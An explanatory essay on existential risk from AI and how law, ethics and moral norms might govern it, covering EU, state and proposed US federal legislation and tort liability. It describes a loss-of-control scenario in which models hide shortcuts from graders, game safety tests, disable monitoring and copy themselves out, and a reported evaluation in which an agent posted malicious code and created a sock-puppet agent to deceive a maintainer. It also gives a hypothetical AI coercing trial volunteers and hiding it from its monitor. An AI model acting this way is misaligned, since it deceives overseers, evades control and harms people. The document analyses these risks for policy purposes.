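# What Laws, Ethics and Morals Can and Cannot Do About Existential Risk from AI

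## Existential risk from AI and the tools for governing it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Such a loss could occur even if everyone survived, for example if people could never again decide anything important for themselves. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. Some AI researchers, and the heads of some companies that build AI, now think advanced AI poses an existential risk. What statutes, treaties, lawsuits, ethics codes and ordinary moral disapproval could do about it depends first on how the harm would happen.

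### Two routes to catastrophe

One of the two routes researchers discuss most is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name three conditions for it in the second *International AI Safety Report*. The systems must be capable enough to undermine human control, they must tend to use those capabilities to do so, and people must deploy them where they have enough access to do harm.

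In a typical scenario, a developer, the company that trains a model, rewards the model for high scores on a vast number of tasks. The scores only roughly track what the developer wants, so training also strengthens shortcuts, including some that the model conceals from the graders. This is a failure of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The model does well in safety tests, partly because it can tell a test from real use. The developer then runs thousands of copies on its own computers, where they write code and help train the next model. Some disable monitoring that blocks their tasks and copy themselves to outside machines. By the time staff notice, hospitals, banks and power grids depend on the same systems, and nobody can simply switch them off.

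The deceptive step of this story has happened on a small scale, against a real person, though the incident was far from a takeover. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports an incident from a 2026 safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. An agent running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, posted malicious code on a public code-sharing site to complete a challenge. To get past a human maintainer, it created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued for accepting the code.

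The other route is catastrophic misuse. For example, someone who wants to start a pandemic but lacks the training could have an AI model explain the published science, plan the work and diagnose each failed laboratory step. If a careless supplier shipped the genetic material, the pathogen could get out. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but the refusals can be cheap to remove. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million. After about $200 of further training, the model gave step-by-step help with recreating the 1918 influenza virus.

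Experts still disagree about how much such help adds to the danger. Some cited by Bengio and colleagues think that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still stop most novices. A pandemic would also have to kill nearly everyone, or wreck civilisation beyond repair, to be existential. Misuse therefore looks more likely to cause a catastrophe than to cause extinction.

### Who takes the risk seriously

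In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual public series on AI safety hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. Christiano helped develop the method that trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, part of the organisation that makes ChatGPT. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened by claiming "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge on Earth, and that nobody, including the US president, could stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

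A week later he told a podcast that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Hinton told the Toronto audience that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, is closer than he had believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Field reports that he compared the problem to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, except that the gap in intelligence could be much larger.

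When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A share prospectus is weak evidence of what a company believes, because companies list even remote risks to protect themselves from lawsuits. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and no securities rule required him to give that estimate.

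All these numbers are personal judgements, because nobody can calculate a frequency for something that has never happened. Other experts reject the scenario outright. According to Bengio and colleagues, these experts argue either that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Why markets may not contain the risk

Market pressure reduces some kinds of danger. If a coding assistant deletes its customers' files, they stop using it, and its maker fixes the fault or goes out of business. This works because the failure is visible and frequent, and because customers survive it and can respond.

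Existential risk has none of those features, and it is also an externality, because it falls on people who did not decide to create it. A developer that launches six months early gains customers, investors and talented staff. If the launch adds a small chance of catastrophe, billions of people bear that risk, and nearly all of them own no shares in the company and had no say in the decision.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If they follow one common rule, set to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Gan took the 75% as an input from a forecasting group's scenario, so the size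 of the gap illustrates his argument and is not a forecast.

Two forces push each lab to go faster. It counts only its own share of the hazard its speed adds, and it wants to beat the others to a commercial prize. Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the hazard before a lab will accept it. At the racing pace, one more month would lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) by 0.083. A lab moved only by impatience and disregard for the others' share of the hazard would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0075, less than a tenth as much, so the race to be first must be why the labs refuse. Even a common rule for the labs counts only what they themselves stand to lose, so it could still allow more risk than the public would accept.

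The prospect of dying in the catastrophe themselves may not make AI developers more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is a formal model of a race in which the catastrophe enters every developer's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. Making the catastrophe worse therefore deters nobody in the model. A lab that expects a rival to launch the same dangerous system next month cannot save itself by waiting, and it would lose the prize if it did. In Gan's model, by contrast, each lab can lower the danger a little by slowing down. But when only one lab adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule binding all of them.

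### Four ways to influence a decision

Hard law consists of rules that courts or agencies can enforce, such as statutes, regulations and binding treaties. Soft law consists of standards, codes and pledges that set expectations but no court or agency enforces directly. Professional ethics are the duties that members of an occupation owe to the public. They are often written in a code, and older professions can expel members who violate them. A moral norm is a shared belief that an act is wrong, upheld by conscience and by other people's disapproval.

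Suppose a lab has finished a model worth billions in sales. Its tests cannot rule out that the model would help a novice build a biological weapon. Better safeguards would take two months, and a rival plans to launch in three weeks. (Several developers faced a milder version of this in 2025 and released their models with extra safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues recount.)

If a statute forbids releasing an AI system without an agency's approval, a lab's lawyers will tell its chief executive that launching before approval is illegal. A competitor's launch date then no longer matters much, because the same statute applies to the competitor.

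Under soft law, the chief executive may launch but will face consequences. If the company has published a safety framework, a document stating which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, journalists and large customers will quote it. The best-known current pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary.

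Professional ethics apply to the individual engineer who signs the test report. A structural engineer who certifies an unsafe bridge can lose the right to practise. No comparable body licenses the people who train AI models, so an engineer can sign off on an unsafe model and keep working in the field, but risks being fired for refusing.

Moral norms influence everyone involved in a decision, even when no outsider would ever find out about it. Arbel and colleagues argue for a norm that people have a duty to err on the side of caution where extinction is possible, even if that means giving up large benefits, because later generations can always choose to speed up development. A chief executive may share that belief and still launch a risky system, reasoning that the rival is more reckless and that the world is safer if the careful company stays ahead.

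The categories also overlap. In 1964 the World Medical Association adopted the Helsinki guidelines on medical research with human subjects, which are not binding by themselves. Countries later wrote them into national law and journals refused studies that ignored them, so a researcher who breaks them today faces serious consequences.

### What an enforceable rule needs

A legislature can pass a statute that cannot be enforced. For example, a one-sentence law might prohibit developers from releasing any dangerous frontier model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time.

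The drafters of a law on dangerous AI would first have to define what it covers. Courts can't measure "dangerous" directly, so legislators tend to look for something they can count. One option is a compute threshold, which applies the law to models trained with more than a set number of calculations, such as 10^26. A threshold is clear, but it can become a less accurate measure of danger over time. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions, which a count of training calculations misses.

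Somebody must also be able to detect when a rule is broken. Developers know what data they used, what went wrong in training and how the model scored on internal tests, and they keep much of this private. Even an inspector who gets access must rely on tests that can miss important problems.

Finally, breaking a rule must have consequences that matter to whoever the rule binds. Suppose a company expects to gain $5 billion by launching early and sees a one-in-ten chance that the regulator will find out. If it weighs only expected profit, no fine below $50 billion will stop it. Prison for executives or an order to shut down the model might deter it more than a fine. The White House Accord would fail this test even if its definitions and audits were perfect because, as Gan observes, it sets no penalties, and it doesn't limit how fast the signatories develop AI.

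### Acting in time

Even a well-designed rule can come too early or too late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, the economy depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which governments may lock in useless rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

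The pacing problem, which is related but separate, is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. If a parliament could legislate in a week, that would solve the pacing problem, but lawmakers would still face the Collingridge dilemma because they would not know what rules to write.

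Laws mostly improve in response to repeated harm. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and regulators change the rules for other aircraft. Judges refine the law of negligence one injury at a time. After an extinction, nobody would be left to revise the law, bring a claim or receive compensation, and a penalty that could only be imposed afterwards would not deter anyone. Liability, the usual way of making companies pay for damage, would also fall short in disasters much smaller than extinction. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

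The law can therefore address extinction only beforehand, using forecasts, tests and near misses. Arbel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for more ordinary reasons. Courts lack resources, AI harms are hard to trace to a culprit, enforcement is slow and penalties may be too small, so they want regulators to review systems during development and again before release. Lawmakers can learn from near misses, but it is hard to know in advance whether small failures resemble the large one closely enough for the lessons to apply.

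### Six positions and four questions

Many lawyers and safety researchers want national governments to test frontier models and license the companies that build them. Others would hold developers liable for the risks they create, to give them a reason to reduce those risks. Some think tests and damages awards are inadequate to the danger and want more drastic measures, such as laws and treaties that ban or slow development of the most advanced AI. Advocates of soft law expect standards, professional codes and moral norms to develop faster than legislation and to apply where statutes cannot. Another group would design AI systems to obey the law. Opponents of regulating for existential risk think the danger is too speculative to justify the downsides they expect, including lost benefits and concentrated power.

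People disagree about whether law can keep pace with AI, whether regulators can measure danger before it does harm, whether developers keep promises that go against their own interests, and whether anyone can make rival companies and countries obey the same limit.

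## Testing and licensing AI developers under national law

Many people who worry about existential risk from AI want governments to regulate frontier developers much as they regulate aircraft and drug makers, with mandatory tests, outside inspectors and a regulator that can refuse permission. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new type of jet before an airline can carry passengers in it, and can ground the fleet later if a fault turns up. A drug company has to show a regulator its trial results before it can sell a new medicine.

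### The case for an AI regulator

The best-known case for such rules is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Amodei, who heads a company that they would bind. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people when companies design or operate them badly. He wants outsiders to test the most capable models before release and the government to be able to block or reverse a release.

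The comparison with aircraft certification is a good one in several ways. People outside an AI company can't check what its model will do, just as passengers can't inspect a jet's wiring, so someone with access and technical staff has to do it for them. Inspection also happens before the harm, which is the only time it could help against extinction. And when every manufacturer needs the same certificate, careful ones no longer lose customers to careless ones.

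Amodei thought differently in 2023 and 2024, when he expected legislation to miss the important risks, partly because of Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary rules. He writes that when the company gave itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, items that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. So Anthropic backed laws that only required developers to disclose their tests and incidents. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws, changed his view of the timing. He thinks biological risks may soon follow, and serious risks from autonomous AI not long after.

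He also concedes that the FAA may soon be the wrong model. If the most powerful systems come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material, he says, governments may need more aggressive measures than the ones he proposes. This matters to readers mainly concerned about extinction, because it means the best-known plan for an AI regulator is designed for dangers just short of that. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Axios predicted that critics would also accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

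### From safety plan to stop order

Anthropic (2026) published a detailed design alongside the essay. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 calculations and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Universities and small start-ups would fall outside it. (Whether a count of calculations picks out the dangerous models is a separate problem.)

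A covered developer would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of those worse. A named executive would be responsible for the framework, and the company would certify to the regulator each year that it had complied. At least every six months, it would also publish a report on the risk that remains after its safeguards, covering the models it sells and any substantially riskier ones it uses only internally. Internal use matters because, in the loss-of-control scenario described earlier, the copies that escaped were running on the developer's own computers.

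Within six months of the law's passage, the developer would have to engage an outside evaluator with no financial interest in it. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report, access to the most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions, then state in a published review where it disagreed. Companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests government agencies could rate evaluators on rigour and assign the best ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Amodei would also accept a government agency doing the work itself, as the FAA does.

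Developers would report serious incidents to the regulator within 15 days. These include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with enough hardware could use to run a copy) and any loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Reports of such deception are the most likely to give useful warning of a takeover, because they are required even if nobody has been hurt.

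Anthropic lists several powers a law could give a regulator: to fine a developer, to forbid it to release further models until it fixed the violation and, in extreme cases, to make it restrict a model already in use. The regulator could act if paperwork was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluation lacked enough time or access, or if the developer or the evaluator found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. An optional limit would bar the regulator from acting on its own assessment of the risk. This would make it harder for a president to punish a company he disliked, but an official who spotted a danger that the company and its evaluator had both missed would have no power to intervene.

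Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue, because a fixed fine large enough to ruin a small developer could be negligible for a large one.

### What is already law

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties, in Article 55, apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer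 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which no state official can do under the California or New York law.

Article 55 is short, and most of the practical detail is in a code of practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code binds only its signatories. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, removed the Commission's power to extend the code to other developers, and nobody has yet finished the formal technical standards that would give a developer a legal presumption of compliance. A company that refuses to sign must still obey Article 55, but it has more room to argue about what the article requires.

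California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties fall only on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. To comply, Anthropic published a framework in December 2025 that sorts its models into capability tiers and describes its approach to safeguards.

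New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature's original version would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated the removal of that clause. Illinois has since passed SB 315, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three states' laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

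CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern across the states up to June 2026. The strictest bills failed, and the ones that passed mostly required what the industry was already doing. These laws still have some use, because companies can no longer legally drop those practices whenever they like, but they fall far short of FAA-style regulation.

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models. Elsewhere, binding duties to test AI are very rare. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the EU itself, and found 136 provisions on evaluating AI. Only six were in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, applied to the company that built the model. (Their abstract counts only the EU's, apparently because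 Korea's duty covers AI businesses in general.) Ninety of the 136 provisions let the party concerned assess itself, while thirty allowed for an independent outside assessor. Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding duties for developers but have not enacted them.

A comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act found three gaps in how they handle incidents. Neither law requires developers to report near misses, requires related incidents to be counted together when each is too small to report, or allows a case to be escalated because the harm would be irreversible. These gaps are serious, given how much lawmakers would have to rely on near misses.

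### Bills before Congress

Congress could do more than any of these governments because so many of the leading developers are American. By December 2026, its members had introduced several bills, but none had become law.

The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) went to House committees on 23 July 2026. Its main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who said in a post that CFO Dive quotes, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system." The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer:

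- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, or started to, would publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, would also publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and pay for an annual audit of whether it had followed the framework.
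- A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also retain a verifier that the Commerce Department had licensed, with access to its records at any time. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, and the audit in the tier below only checks that the company did what it wrote down.

If a verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. At any hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

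Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day, and defying an order up to $10 million a day. Six months of defiance at the top rate would come to about $1.8 billion for a single violation, less than the $5 billion the company in the earlier example expected to gain by launching early. The main deterrent is that wilful defiance would also be a crime.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise the compute threshold but never lower it, even if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill also drops the whistleblower protections that were in its sponsors' June draft. An employee could lose their job for reporting a danger to the government through the bill's confidential channel.

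In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune negotiated a different approach with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. According to Reuters, in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. They disagreed about who should run the tests, and Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported at the end of September that the talks had stalled.

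Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks. Roll Call reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) that she published principles for AI safety in October. Under them, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would write the safety standards, and government and outside testers would check models continuously. She left the penalties to be decided later.

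On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and had not meant to make public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm of blocking the model, but the draft has no provision for weighing the harm of leaving it in use. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

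Anthropic had listed the court requirement as an option in June, so it is less of a reversal than some critics suggested. But in June the company had paired it with temporary orders or fast-tracked lawsuits for emergencies, and had also proposed published standards for evaluators and perhaps licences. The weak rules for evaluators are harder to defend, because if companies can pick any auditor and no auditor needs a licence, an auditor that keeps finding problems will run out of clients.

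Two stronger bills followed within weeks. On 19 November, House members Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It includes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In the first week of December, the three published a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act. Of all these bills, only Schiff's would create a true licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford say in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that Schiff's bill would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law.

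The table compares the main laws and proposals.

| Law or bill | Who it covers | Testing | Power to stop a model | Penalty | Effect on US state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 calculations | By the developer; the Commission can run its own | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
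| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 calculations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | By the developer, under its own framework | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Is a state law |
| New York RAISE Act | Close to SB 53 | By the developer, under its own framework | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Is a state law |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Above 10^26 calculations, with more duties for bigger companies | Annual audit; licensed verifier for the biggest | Commerce Department orders lasting 45 or 90 days | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an order | Overrides state frontier safety laws; November revision leaves stronger ones alone |
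| SAFE AI Act outline | Frontier models | Outside checks on developers' work | Emergency orders | Civil penalties | States may go further |
| Senate draft | Most advanced models | Disputed | Government may block; company may sue | No text published | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's June framework and October bill | June: above 10^25 calculations, plus high revenue or spending | June: independent evaluators. October: evaluators certify themselves | June: several options. October: only through a federal court | June: fines that grow with revenue | June: override only with a rigorous federal law. October: overrides state frontier laws |

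### The fight over preemption

Preemption, the subject of the table's last column, has caused more trouble in Washington than the rest of the table. It is the rule by which US federal law displaces state law on the same subject, so Congress can use a federal AI law to add to California's requirements or to override them.

Supporters of preemption first sought a moratorium on state AI laws through Congress, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from a budget bill. In November President Trump urged Congress to pass a single federal standard, and in December, before Congress had passed one, he signed an executive order on state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered burdensome. The order also threatened some of those states' federal broadband money. But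 an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. The administration needed a court ruling or an act of Congress to displace it. Trump was still urging Congress to pass one by June, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

Many companies want preemption so that they don't have to follow different rules in every state, and Trump officials say it would help innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. There is also a democratic argument for preemption. Because a developer sells much the same model everywhere, the strictest large state can end up setting policy for people who never voted there. For frontier safety, though, the rules don't vary much between states, because the three state laws have broadly similar requirements.

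Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says the draft turned a floor into "a federal ceiling". Some conservatives also objected, and the Texas Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would override so much state law.

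The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower. It exempted general laws, rules on how people use AI and laws protecting children, but its sponsors named the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets in their summary. In September, ARI (2026) and many other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to Senate leaders asking for a strong federal minimum that states could exceed.

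Anthropic's position shifted in the other direction. In June it opposed preemption unless Congress passed a regime at least as strong as the toughest measures in its framework, and even then wanted state courts to keep their ordinary powers over liability. Its October bill would have replaced the state frontier laws with the weaker federal system just described, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and would change.

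By December, none of the three main bills, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. A weak federal law would now do less harm, because California could still add to it. Under the July version, a mistake in the federal law would have bound every state until Congress fixed it.

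### How safe is safe enough?

A developer could satisfy much of this legislation and still release a dangerous model. SB 53 requires a company to publish the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous and to act as it said it would, but it lets the company choose those thresholds. A company that sets lenient thresholds and follows them is in compliance. It can also loosen a threshold later by changing its framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days.

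FAA guidance for airliners accepts a failure that would bring down the aircraft only if engineers expect it no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Schwab and colleagues found almost no comparable thresholds for AI. The great majority of provisions that call for safety testing specify the test but not what would count as failing it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a common hazard scale and proposes one. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens, and set required safeguards for each level. They would have six months to publish the scale.

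Amodei's experience with rigid lists is the best reply to this. Nobody yet knows which measurements predict a catastrophe, and a legislature that wrote today's guesses into a statute might be stuck with them for a decade. If developers publish their frameworks, outsiders can at least criticise them, prosecutors can enforce them and regulators can build standards from the resulting practice. Anthropic's June design would go further by requiring risk reports to contain enough public reasoning for a reader to reach roughly the same conclusion about the risk as someone with full access.

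The FRONTIER Act goes beyond disclosure by defining an acceptable level of safety as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. For extinction, the result still depends mostly on a guess about probability. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $200 billion, and a verifier values a human life at $10 million, in the range US agencies use. Killing all eight billion people alive would then count as a loss of $80 quadrillion. If the chance of that is one in a million, the expected loss is $80 billion and the model passes, but if the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $800 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently tell those two probabilities apart, and the calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

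The US drug regulator doesn't rely on a number either. It asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, which is close to the FRONTIER Act's wording. People trust the answer because the agency has trial data and the company doesn't make the decision. AI regulators have no equivalent data, at least for an AI takeover, but they could still take the decision away from the company. The state laws are weakest on this point, because in California and New York the developer judges its own model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier would judge the biggest developers' safeguards, using methods that the verifier had proposed and the government had approved. The verifier could lose its licence if models it had passed turned out not to be safe enough. ARI thinks even approved private assessors should wait until a healthy market for them exists, and that the government must always keep the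 power to act when they fail.

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could halt a model that failed its assessment only after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe, and would then have to defend the finding. Anthropic's October bill would make the government prove its case to a judge before halting a model. Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay unreleased until the regulator approved it, so a developer that could not show its model was safe would have to keep working on it.

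## Making developers pay for the risks they create

The toughest bills before Congress rely on someone outside the company to judge whether a model is safe enough. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would leave most of that judgement to developers and charge them for the risks they take. He would do this through tort law, which lets injured people claim money from whoever injured them. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that developers take too many risks because other people bear most of the harm, so the direct remedy is to make developers pay for it.

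In principle, a tax could also make developers pay for the risks they create. Governments can tax carbon dioxide because every tonne does roughly the same damage, but nobody can measure how much danger a particular training run adds. Weil expects that people will usually be able to trace an AI accident to one system and the company behind it, so a court can make that company pay after the accident.

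A regulator has to know which precautions work before it can require them, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. But a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for precautions no regulator has thought of. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in the online journal Lawfare that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments set up proper regulation. Weil would instead use regulation to fill the gaps in liability.

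### Negligence and strict liability

Most injury claims in the United States depend on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Suppose an AI agent running a chemical plant opens the wrong valve and releases gas that injures fifty people. To win, the victims would have to name a reasonable precaution that the developer neglected and show that it would have prevented the leak. Weil calls this extremely difficult in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his law review article. Under current law, the victims couldn't simply argue that the developer should never have built the system.

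Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm its AI causes even if it was careful. US courts already apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that stay very risky no matter how careful people are. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite and one who keeps a pet tiger. Courts could treat the training of unpredictable AI systems the same way, or a state legislature could require them to. The doctrine fits developers better than their customers, because only a few companies train frontier models, while using them is common.

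The usual objection is that strict liability would stop useful products. Weil replies that it would stop only those whose risks exceed their benefits. That is true if the developer collects the benefits, but developers often don't. For example, a model might earn its maker $5 billion, give users another $50 billion of value and cause $10 billion of expected harm. Society would gain from the launch, but a strictly liable developer would cancel it. Weil would fix this with grants, prizes and tax credits for beneficial AI, so his scheme needs a legislature that allocates subsidies well and courts that assess harm well.

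### Charging for a near miss

Neither rule deals with the largest harms. A company worth $200 billion loses everything whether it does $200 billion of damage or $10 trillion, so the other $9.8 trillion has no effect on its decisions. Weil proposes charging the company for the risk of catastrophe early, when a smaller accident reveals that risk. He would use punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation in order to punish and deter.

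He imagines an AI system that is running a clinical trial and can't find enough volunteers. It tricks and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its operators and from the AI that monitors it. The drug does $100,000 worth of harm to each of 100 people. If the court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, the expected cost is $2 billion. Each victim would therefore get $20 million in punitive damages, as well as $100,000 for the harm itself.

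The clinical trial example counts the expected cost once, which is enough only if the accident was certain to happen. A developer can take the same risk, have no accident and pay nothing. To make up for the times when the developer pays nothing, the court has to divide the expected cost by the chance of an accident that leads to a successful claim.

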